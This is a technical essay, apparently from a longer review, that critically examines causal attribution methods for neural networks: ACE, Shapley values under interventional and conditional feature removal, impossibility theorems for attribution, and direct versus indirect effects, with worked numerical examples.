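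The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ shows how far off this can be, where $x_1$ ranges from −1 to 1 and $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The true average output rises steadily from 0 at $x_1 = -1$ to 1 at $x_1 = 1$. The estimator sets $x_2$ to its mean of 0 and returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which is flat for negative values and then rises. The true ACE of $x_1 = -1$ is −0.5, but the estimated one is −0.25. The estimator can therefore bring back the flat stretches that made the plain gradient misleading. Sampling has random error that shrinks as the sample grows, but the quadratic approximation has a systematic error that more data would not remove.

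In the last step, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute the interventional expectation at evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and fit a polynomial through the results by Bayesian linear regression, choosing the degree that makes the computed values most probable. They call the fitted polynomial a causal regressor. Integrating it over the range gives the baseline, and after that, computing the ACE of any new value takes one evaluation of the polynomial. They suggest computing more points where the regression's predictive variance is too high. This variance describes how well the polynomial fits the estimates but doesn't measure the error of the estimates themselves.

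### Testing the axioms

Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that it is "trivial to see" that ACE satisfies every axiom they list except completeness. Three of the axioms are worth checking.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) states the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues in two parts. If an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. If changing a feature never affects the network's output, its score must be zero. The plain gradient fails the first part on $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat for $x$ above 1. ACE does better on this function. The output averages 0.75 for $x$ between 0 and 2 and equals 1 at $x = 2$, so the ACE of $x = 2$ is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

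Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that the axiom holds because ACE uses a reference baseline, but ACE can still violate it when a function has two inputs. The interaction from the running example, $f(a, b) = (a - 5)(b - 50)$, shows this on its own, with the same distributions as before. For any fixed value of $a$, the factor $b - 50$ averages to zero, so the interventional expectation is always zero, and so is the ACE of $a$. The ACE of $b$ is always zero for the same reason. Yet at $a = 10$, changing $b$ from 0 to 100 raises the output by 500, from −250 to 250. IG with $(10, 0)$ as its baseline attributes the full 500 to $b$.

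A defender could reasonably say that the axiom doesn't apply, because ACE compares average outputs and has no baseline input, but this means giving up the claim to satisfy the axiom. The second part does hold, since a feature that never affects the output has a constant interventional expectation. However, an ACE of zero doesn't show that the network ignores a feature. Even a simple network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins shows heads has an ACE of zero for both coins. Balasubramanian (2022), one of the original paper's four authors, writes in the workshop slides *Causal Perspectives in Explaining Neural Network Models* that the method satisfies all important axioms "(almost)".

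The claim about constant shifts holds up better. Suppose someone records $a$ with 10 added to every value, and an otherwise identical network subtracts the 10 again. An attribution method should give the same scores as before. ACE does: the value 3 becomes 13, the range becomes 10 to 20, the interventional expectation is still 150 and the baseline still 250. This works because the range moves with the data. If one uses the option of a fixed reference value and leaves it at 0, the result changes from 150 to 650. IG behaves in the same way, failing with a fixed all-zero baseline and passing with the population mean. What protects a method from shifts is a baseline computed from the data, with or without a causal model. (The Bayesian fit weakens the guarantee slightly, because a prior that pulls the polynomial's coefficients towards zero has a different effect after a shift.)

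Symmetry fails in the running example. The two factors of a product have interchangeable roles, their baselines are both 250, and at $(5, 5)$ their values are equal. But the ACE of $a = 5$ is 0 and the ACE of $b = 5$ is −225. These scores are defensible, since 5 is an average value for $a$ and a very low one for $b$. They depend on the distributions of the two inputs, which an axiom about the function alone does not take into account.

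### What the experiments tested

The first experiment uses the Iris data, which contain four measurements of flowers from three species. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network and plotted a causal regressor for each measurement and species. Small petals had positive ACEs for setosa, medium ones for versicolor and large ones for virginica. As a check, they trained a decision tree on the same data. The tree separates the species by thresholds on petal width, and the ACE of petal width for each species was strongly positive in the range that the tree assigns to that species.

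This result is sensible, but agreement with the tree is a weak test. The tree was a second model of the same flowers, so the agreement mainly shows that both models learned the obvious pattern. Partial dependence plots would have shown the same curves, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that no other attribution method can give such a global view of a network.

The second experiment is more informative because it uses synthetic data. Each sequence has 10 to 15 values. The first three come from a normal distribution around 1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and all later values are noise around 0. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small recurrent network, was trained with a single hidden neuron and reached an accuracy of 98.94%. The causal attribution map shows scores of roughly 0.5, 0.7 and 0 for the first three values, while IG's map shows roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

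By construction, all three values carry information about the class, so the zero looks like a mistake. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that it is correct because the network never learned to use the third value. They replaced each of the three values in turn with noise around 0 and measured the test error again:

| Replaced value | Test error |
|---|---|
| none | 1.059% |
| first | 1.068% |
| second | 1.072% |
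| third | 1.059% |

Replacing the third value made no difference. They conclude that the network never uses it, and that biases from the other inputs kept IG from showing this.

The test cannot support a claim that strong. By the same measure, the first two values hardly matter either, since replacing them adds only about 9 and 13 errors per 100,000 sequences. The second value ranks ahead of the first, which matches the causal scores and contradicts IG's order, but the gap of four errors per 100,000 is very small next to scores of 0.5 and 0.7. The error rate also changes only when a prediction switches class, so the table would look the same if the third value moved the output from 0.99 to 0.95.

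IG uses only the network, the input and the baseline, so its score for the third value can't come from correlations in the data. A score of 0.2 means that the network's output depends on the third value somewhere on the path between baseline and input, because otherwise every derivative in the average would be zero and so would the score. The first two values probably determine the output when they are near 1 or −1, as they always are in the data, while the third still affects it when they are weaker, as they are partway along the path from a neutral baseline. Both maps could then be right, because ACE would describe the network on typical sequences, while IG would include its behaviour on sequences that never occur.

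Two details make the zero harder to interpret. Chattopadhyay and colleagues removed all negative scores from the maps, so the zero could stand for a negative number. The quadratic approximation is also centred on the average training sequence, which is close to 0 at every position and therefore lies halfway between the classes, where there are no data.

The paper's last experiment comes closest to a test with known answers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST. This network learns to generate images from a short list of numbers. Ten of these inputs select the digit, and ten others vary its appearance. The researchers then computed the ACE of these inputs on every pixel of the generated image.

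Selecting a digit had positive effects on the pixels where that digit appears. Of the ten other inputs, one rotated the digit, one changed its size and the rest had no visible effect. Changing the same inputs by hand produced images with the same effects. This is unsurprising, because the check compared the average result of an intervention with individual results of the same intervention. The experiment also did not test the Taylor estimator, because the inputs of a generator have a known distribution and Chattopadhyay and colleagues could sample from it instead of using the approximation.

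The paper's evidence thus consists of curves and saliency maps for a handful of cases. The paper includes no test of stability, such as measuring how much the scores change when the inputs are perturbed, the networks are retrained or new training samples are drawn. By definition, the ACE of $a = 3$ does not change when $b$ changes, so this needs no experiment.

### Later uses

Kancheti and colleagues start from expert knowledge of how an input ought to affect the output, and train the network to match it. Their motivating example is a network that predicts body mass index from data in which everyone with a high calorie intake is also a dedicated runner. The network may learn that eating more makes people thinner, and will then be wrong about people who don't run.

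Their method, CREDO, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. An expert supplies the shape of the effect, such as "rising" or "zero", and the method turns the shape into a function with a known slope. The penalty is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max\big\{0,\ \lVert \nabla_j f \odot M - \delta G^j \rVert_1 - \epsilon \big\}$$

where $\nabla_j f$ contains the network's derivatives at training example $j$, $\delta G^j$ contains the slopes that the expert wants, $M$ selects the inputs for which there is such knowledge, and $\epsilon$ is a margin of tolerance. Matching slopes avoids the choice of a baseline, and it avoids computing interventional expectations during training. A method for controlling causal effects thus works entirely through gradients. Kancheti and colleagues use the 2019 estimator only afterwards, to check the result. (They also distinguish direct from total effects, which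 matters when inputs cause one another.)

On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, the target effect of race was zero. CREDO reduced the typical distance between the learned effect and zero from 0.055 to 0.016 for the input "African American", while accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.1%. On a data set of cars, ordinary training produced an effect of engine displacement on mileage that ran against the expected direction, with a correlation of −0.95 between the learned and expected curves. CREDO raised the correlation to 0.98. The results on Boston house prices were mixed. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.3%, and for the crime rate, one measure of the distance between curves improved while a second got much worse.

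In the fairness case, as with the zero-ACE product, race can have an ACE of zero even if the network raises the predicted risk for some defendants and lowers it for others by the same amount. CREDO's penalty partly guards against this because it acts on the derivative at every training example, so derivatives of opposite sign cannot cancel. But the ACE used to evaluate the trained network would not reveal the problem.

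Kancheti and colleagues also added noise to the test data. With the strongest noise, accuracy on the car data was 79.7% for CREDO and 68.4% for ordinary training. With the weakest noise, CREDO was slightly less accurate, at 84.8% against 86.1%. These figures measure the stability of predictions and don't show whether either network's attributions were stable.

In *Contrastive ACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) apply the measure to domain generalisation, which means training on some kinds of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and then classifying another kind, such as sketches. For each image, they compute the ACEs of the internal features that feed the final classifier and collect them in a vector. They then add a loss that pulls together the vectors of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. The idea is that the mechanism leading from features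 to label should be the same in every domain.

Average accuracy was only slightly higher than with ordinary training. It rose from 98.1% to 98.5% on rotated digits, from 77.8% to 78.1% on a collection of four photo data sets, and from 87.2% to 87.3% on a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each figure comes from two runs, and the reported variation within single domains is often larger than the gain. It is also doubtful how much of the gain comes from causality, because the final classifier is linear. For a linear function, the ACE of a feature is its weight times its distance from the middle of its range. Pulling together the ACE vectors of two images from the same class therefore pulls together their features, weighted by importance, which a contrastive loss could do without any causal model.

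Other papers have applied the measure to neurons inside the network or changed its definition. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) computes the ACE of every hidden neuron on an unwanted output to find a small set of neurons to repair. It prefers ACE to gradients because, it argues, gradients reflect statistical correlations, but this is hard to reconcile with the proof by Kancheti and colleagues that the slope of ACE is an average gradient. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) surveys such methods and divides them into interventions on input features and on neurons. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) replaces the difference between average outputs with a divergence between the output distributions before and after an intervention.

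Khademi and Honavar propose an estimator meant to work for any black box. They object that the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues requires access to the network's structure and weights. They borrow their approach from medical statistics, where researchers often cannot run an experiment. They record a model's inputs and outputs, treat one input as the treatment, and weight the records so that this input is no longer associated with the others. They then estimate the effect by regressing the output on that input in the weighted data. They try six ways of weighting the records.

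The objection is weaker than it seems. The exact Hessian does require access to the network, but the eigenvector shortcut and plain averaging over rows of data need only forward passes. Khademi and Honavar themselves assume that a user can supply any input and observe the response. Such a user can carry out an intervention directly and doesn't need to estimate its effect from passive records.

On 1,000 samples of the synthetic data with three informative values, Khademi and Honavar found clear effects for all three under all six weightings, with $p$ below 0.01. This matches how the data were made but conflicts with the zero that Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported for the third value in 2019, although Khademi and Honavar say that the results agree. The comparison is imperfect because they describe their network as a three-layer one, while the original was a GRU. But the data alone could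 hardly have settled the third value's effect. The first three values are always all near 1 or all near −1, so no weighting can show what the network does when the third differs from the other two. The estimates for the third value ranged from 0.54 to 2.26 depending on the weighting.

They also report that none of the nine noise values had an effect, although the ninth has a $p$-value of 0.04 in four of the six weightings, below their threshold of 0.05. One false positive in nine tests at that threshold would not be unusual.

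The weakness is most visible in their study of Parkinson's disease, where a network predicts the severity of symptoms from age, gender and 16 measurements of the voice. For age, the six estimates are close together, between 15.2 and 16.8. Several of the voice measurements are different ways of quantifying jitter, the small irregularities in pitch, and they rise and fall together. Although the network was the same, the estimated effect of one of these measurements on the predicted severity was about −4,800 with one weighting and about +23,800 with another, both with $p$ below 0.01.

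## Removing features by intervention or by conditioning

ACE scores each input separately and doesn't assign the interaction between inputs to any of them. In the product example at $(3, 100)$, the two ACEs add up to 150, although the output of 300 is only 50 above its average of 250. The Shapley value also divides the interaction among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to share a group's earnings among its members. It became popular for attribution through SHAP, a method and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented in 2017.

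### The Shapley value

Imagine that the features join a game one at a time. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. When feature $i$ joins, it contributes $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which depends on the features that are already there. The Shapley value averages this contribution over all the orders in which $n$ features can join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

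Here $N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

In the product example, let $v(S)$ be the average output when we set the features in $S$ to their values in the input and let the others vary as usual. For the input $(3, 100)$, the average output is 250 with no feature set, 150 with only $a$ set, 500 with only $b$ set, and 300 with both set.

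| | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ joins first | −100 | 150 | 50 |
| $b$ joins first | −200 | 250 | 50 |
| Shapley value | −150 | 200 | 50 |
| ACE | −100 | 250 | 150 |

The ACE of each input is its contribution when it is added first. The Shapley value adds half the interaction of −100 to each ACE, so the scores now sum to $300 - 250$. IG with the population mean as its baseline gave the same two scores, but the two methods do not always agree. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with an all-zero baseline, IG gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at zero until both features are present.

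Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total meets four conditions:

- the scores add up to the total;
- features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores;
- a feature that never contributes gets zero;
- if two games are added together, so are the scores.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that the last condition suits attribution. They point out that when a network multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, the Shapley value gives every input an equal share of the output, whatever its value. The function $(a - 5)(b - 50)$, for which both ACEs are always zero, is an example. At $(10, 51)$ the output is 5 and each input scores 2.5, although $a$ is at the top of its range and $b$ is barely above its mean. The Shapley value reflects the interaction that ACE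 misses, but it doesn't show how the inputs interact.

### Two rules for a missing feature

A trained network cannot run with some of its inputs missing. To compute $v(S)$, one therefore needs a rule for filling in the features outside $S$, which I will write as $\bar S$. There are two main candidates:

$$\text{Interventional removal:}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

$$\text{Conditional removal:}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

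Interventional removal draws the missing features from their usual joint distribution, whatever values the kept features have, while conditional removal draws them only from cases that match those values. The two rules agree when the features are independent, as in the product example. They disagree in the coin-flip example, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ record the same flip, the network outputs $x_1$ whatever $x_2$ is, and the input to explain is $(1, 1)$.

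| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with no feature kept | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $v$ with $x_1$ kept | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with $x_2$ kept | 1/2 | 1 |
| $v$ with both kept | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 1/4 |

Under conditional removal, $x_2$ raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its score is the average, 1/4. The input that the network copies gets the same score, even though the network ignores $x_2$.

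Janzing and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the condition that a feature which never contributes gets zero, because Shapley's conditions apply to $v$ and not to $f$. Conditional removal makes $v$ depend on $x_2$ even though $f$ does not.

Janzing and colleagues explain a supposed failure of symmetry in the same way. Suppose the output is $x_1 + x_2$ and each input is 1 or 2, but $x_1$ is 2 in 90% of cases and $x_2$ is 2 in only half. At $(2, 2)$, $x_1$ scores 0.1 and $x_2$ scores 0.5, although they have the same value and the same role. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable because the value of $x_2$ is further from its mean, which also justifies ACE's asymmetry.

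### The argument from the do-operator

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional removal is the right rule, because a person who asks what an input contributes is asking what happens when that input changes. Earlier, setting one input number left the other numbers with their usual distribution. The same holds for a set of inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

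The right-hand side is interventional removal. As before, the causal relations between the real features don't matter, because the intervention changes only the numbers fed into the program.

On this view, SHAP's software removes features correctly, although it was meant to approximate conditioning. Lundberg and Lee defined $v$ by conditioning, but conditional expectations are hard to estimate. Their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, therefore assumed that the features were independent and drew the missing ones from their marginal distribution, as the interventional rule requires. Other researchers then tried to improve the software by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately, and Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to discourage this.

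They also tested linear functions, taking the true contribution of feature $j$ to be its weight $\alpha_j$ times the feature's distance from its mean. The first tests used correlated Gaussian data with three and with ten features. They set one weight to zero in the three-feature test and three in the ten-feature test, and drew the rest at random. Another test used 10,299 records of smartphone sensor data from the Human Activity Recognition data set. In each run they picked four of the 561 features and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. Over 1,000 runs of each test, interventional Shapley values were closer to the assumed true contributions than conditional ones were. The interventional values were most precise for the Gaussian features with zero weight.

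These tests take $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct attribution, which *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear function. Interventional removal could therefore err only through sampling, while conditional removal had to err whenever correlations mattered. The tests show how far the two rules can differ, but they give no reason to prefer interventional removal to someone who rejects that definition of the correct attribution.

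### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to interventional removal is that it runs the network on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider a data set in which the third feature is the product of the first two. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ fixed, a third feature drawn from its usual distribution will almost never be 6. The network was never trained on such inputs, so its output depends on how it happens to extrapolate. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a driver's licence held by someone too young to drive.

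The coin data show how much this can matter. Here are four functions that all output 0 at $(0, 0)$ and 1 at $(1, 1)$, the only inputs that ever occur:

| Function | Interventional scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| $x_1x_2$ | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | (5.5, −5) | (1/4, 1/4) |

These functions give the same output on every real case, so training could produce any of them. The last one gets scores of 5.5 and −5 even though its output on real cases stays between 0 and 1. Those scores come from the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, where it outputs 11 and −10.

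A defender of interventional removal can reply that these are different functions and that the scores should reflect the difference. If a clerk mistyped one of the columns, the last function would fail badly and the first might not. This is a good reason to want interventional scores when checking a program for hidden dependencies, but a weaker one when explaining why the program gave its answer in an ordinary case.

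The dependence on extrapolation also has practical consequences. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changed the top-ranked SHAP feature in 68% of 77 public data sets, and it attributes some of the disagreement between trained models to strongly correlated features. Dishonest developers can also exploit unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so that the resulting scores make the models look fair.

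### What conditioning reveals and what it costs

Conditional removal can reveal that a model relies on a feature indirectly, through correlated features. Suppose a lender's program uses an applicant's neighbourhood, which is closely related to race, but has no input for race. An auditor who adds race to the list of features will find an interventional score of zero. The conditional score will usually be nonzero, because race helps to predict the neighbourhood and therefore the program's output.

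Chen and colleagues tried this on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index scored zero under interventional removal, but under conditional removal it received credit and the other features' scores shrank. They suggest that conditional removal could help detect hidden bias, but note that an auditor could also look for proxies by analysing correlations directly.

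A conditional score doesn't show how the network uses a feature. In the table of coin functions, $x_2$ gets 1/4 whether the function copies it, ignores it or multiplies it by −10. An auditor who finds a conditional score for race would still have to test whether the program uses race itself or only the neighbourhood.

Conditional distributions are also hard to estimate, because each set of kept features requires its own and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Researchers therefore model the data with a normal distribution, a weighted average of similar records or a second neural network, and errors in that model affect the scores.

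The scores also depend on which features the analyst lists, as Kumar and colleagues show with a redundant copy. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coins, the network outputs $AB$, and the input is $(1, 1)$. Each feature has a conditional score of 3/8. Now add a column $C$ that always equals $B$ and that the network ignores. The score of $A$ rises to 5/12, while $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. The copy splits the credit for $B$ and moves some of it to $A$, because $A$ is now more likely to join after the information in $B$ is available. Two audits of the same network could therefore report different scores because one listed an extra column. Interventional removal would give $C$ zero and leave the other two scores at 3/8.

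Even with perfect estimates, neither rule guarantees that a high-scoring feature is informative about the network's target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which help a model even though they have no statistical association with its target. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so if the readings are 3 and 1, the output is 2. If the signal and noise are both normal with mean zero and equal variance, the interventional scores are 3 and −1 and the conditional scores are 7/4 and 1/4. The second sensor has a nonzero score either way, although its reading alone doesn't help predict the signal. That is reasonable for an explanation of the model, which uses the second sensor, but it misleads anyone who reads the scores as a list of features correlated with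 the target.

### Is conditioning a causal mistake?

Rozenfeld argues that conditional removal is unsound because it treats correlation as causation. Rozenfeld starts from Shapley values that respect a causal order, in which causes always join before their effects. In the coin example, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, then $x_1$ joins first and gets the full 1/2, and $x_2$ gets zero. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the scores swap. Averaging the two cases gives each feature 1/4, which is exactly its conditional Shapley value.

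The same pattern appears in a linear model $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Rozenfeld gives the conditional score of the first input as

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2)$$

If the network does not use $x_1$ ($\beta_1 = 0$), the score is still $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$, half the effect that $x_1$ would have through $x_2$ if it caused $x_2$ with strength $\rho$. In Rozenfeld's view, conditional removal adds causal links that don't exist, in both directions, and averages over them. Interventional removal suffers from sparse data and poor extrapolation, but these are practical problems that can be at least partly remedied.

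The calculation is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. An average over two causal stories can still correctly measure something that isn't causal. The conditional value $v(S)$ is the best prediction of the network's output, in the sense of least squared error, for someone who knows only the features in $S$. Someone who wants to know how informative each feature is about the output can use these scores without believing that any feature causes another, but it would be a mistake to treat the scores as effects of changing the features. Some problems with interventional removal are also matters of principle rather than practice. If two columns are always equal, no amount of data will show how the network ought to behave when they differ.

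Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's creators, think the choice depends on the purpose. They call interventional removal "true to the model" and conditional removal "true to the data", and illustrate each with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the company LendingClub to predict default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This was nearly certain in advance, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly its interventional score. The experiment is still a fair illustration, because an applicant who wants a different prediction from the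 model needs to know which features it uses.

For the second experiment, they took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by interventional ones, though both did better than chance. If the Lasso keeps the wrong gene from a group, conditional removal gives some of the credit to the right one.

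Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, so that even interventional scores reflect the whole group. This weakens the case for choosing a removal rule to learn about the world, because part of the problem was that the Lasso summarized the biology poorly. Spreading credit also gives scores to genes that do nothing, so either ranking is at best a list of candidates for laboratory experiments.

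Sarpong and Commey conclude that, at a minimum, a Shapley value is underdetermined unless the removal rule is stated. For tabular data, they recommend using interventional scores by default and discussing conditional ones where features have a meaningful structural link. Stating the rule is sometimes not enough. The original version of TreeSHAP, an algorithm for decision trees, estimates conditional expectations from the training records in each branch. Kumar and colleagues note that this method always gives a score of zero to a feature the trees never use, although full conditional removal could give it a nonzero score. A report should therefore also state how the software estimated the missing features.

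### What a score cannot reveal

The sign of a feature's score does not reliably show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output, though people often read it that way, whichever rule they use. In the product example, the score of $a$ at $(3, 100)$ is −150 because 3 is below average, yet raising $a$ by one unit adds 100 to the output.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such readings can be no better than random guessing. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness, measured here from the average output over the baseline, and linearity. By their definition of linearity, if the network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. IG has both properties under mild smoothness conditions, and so does SHAP with interventional removal. Bilodeau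 and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but do not prove one.

A network with one input is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and consider three functions made of straight lines:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

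Each line continues a little beyond 2. With a single input, completeness means the score must equal the output at 2 minus the output at the baseline, 0. A and B therefore get the same score, although raising the input from 2 raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C behave identically near 2 but get very different scores, because the score combines behavior near the input with behavior at the distant baseline.

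The general theorem uses the same construction. For any input and feature, a network's output can respond to the feature in any way nearby, such as rising or falling, and the network can still be given any score by bending its function outside the neighbourhood. Two networks that respond differently can therefore have the same score, and a test based only on the scores cannot tell them apart. In the worst case, its rate of correct detections is no higher than its rate of false alarms, so it does no better than random guessing. The theorem requires that the baseline include some values outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible networks be rich enough to contain the bent functions, as the class of moderate-sized ReLU networks is.

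This result concerns only complete and linear attribution methods, and only questions about how the output responds near a given input. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties. The plain gradient separates A from B immediately. It is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

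ACE is not complete either, but this does little to protect it. With one input, the ACE is also the output at that input minus an average of outputs elsewhere, so the same bending would make it fail too. The full ACE curve is more useful than a single score taken from it. With one input, the curve has the same shape as the function, so its slope shows which way the output moves. With several interacting inputs, the slope is only an average over cases.

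A worst-case theorem does not show whether scores are this misleading for real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that they can be. The first is a calculation for the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ and for a range of baselines, the score and the slope differ in sign between a quarter and a half of the time.

The second is an experiment with five tabular and three image data sets. For each data set they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They determined the right answers by moving the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and running the network. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other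 local methods did much better on some tabular data sets, but every method was near chance on images. The image results are less informative because the features were single pixels, and changing one pixel rarely affects the output much.

One of their examples comes from medicine, where the stakes are higher. Liu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to study which eligibility rules for cancer trials could be relaxed, and took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results. By the theorem, a value near zero is compatible with a large effect. The study's conclusions may still be correct, but the Shapley values alone could not establish them.

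The experiment also contains the remedy, which is to intervene on the feature directly and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit change of the feature, and the question is whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature rises by up to $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen values of the feature, their test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

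$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a change of 0.05, five runs give a detection rate of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several features may change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the same thresholds require about 20,000 runs for a detection rate of roughly 90%.

Interventional Shapley values are averages of direct interventions, so one can often answer a specific question from the separate terms. The score of −150 for $a$ at $(3, 100)$ is the average of a drop of 100 when $b$ varies as usual and a drop of 200 when $b$ stays at 100. Someone who wants to know how much the low value of $a$ reduced the output in this particular case needs the second number, which takes one run of the network with $a$ at its mean of 5 and one with $a$ at 3.

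## When input features cause one another

Changing one input feature and rerunning the network leaves the other features unchanged, but in the system being measured, changing one feature often changes others. For example, some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, so raising the activity of such a regulator also changes the activity of its target genes. Suppose a network uses gene activity to predict how strongly a cell has responded to a drug, but its output depends only on the target gene. ACE, IG and Shapley values with interventional removal all give the regulator a score of zero. This describes the network accurately, but it doesn't help a biologist find out what started the response.

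An example with two genes, one regulating the other, shows what is missing. Let $x_1$ be the regulator's activity and $x_2$ the target's, both measured as differences from their averages. Suppose $x_2 = 2x_1 + N$, where $N$ is independent noise with mean zero, and the network outputs $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. In the cell whose output we want to explain, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$, so the network outputs 5. The regulator contributes 2 of these 5 units and the noise contributes the other 3.

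### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) defines three average effects of changing an input $x_i$ from a reference value $\alpha^*$ to a value $\alpha$. Let $Z$ be the features that $x_i$ directly causes, and $Z(\alpha)$ the values they take after an intervention sets $x_i$ to $\alpha$.

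$$\text{Total:}\quad \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha^*)]$$

$$\text{Direct:}\quad \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha, Z = Z(\alpha^*))] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha^*, Z = Z(\alpha^*))]$$

$$\text{Indirect:}\quad \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha^*, Z = Z(\alpha))] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha^*, Z = Z(\alpha^*))]$$

To measure an input's direct effect, we change the input but hold the features it causes at their old values. To measure its indirect effect, we hold the input at its old value but change those features as the new input would have changed them. In the chain, with zero as the reference value, the regulator has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 2, while the target has a direct effect of 5 and no indirect effect. The total effects of 2 and 5 add up to more than the output, because both include the 2 units that pass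 from the regulator through the target.

Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. That holds in the chain, but it can fail when a feature interacts with something it causes. If the output is $x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ always copies $x_1$, moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, a total effect of 1. But the direct effect is zero because $x_2$ is held at 0, and the indirect effect is zero because $x_1$ is held at 0.

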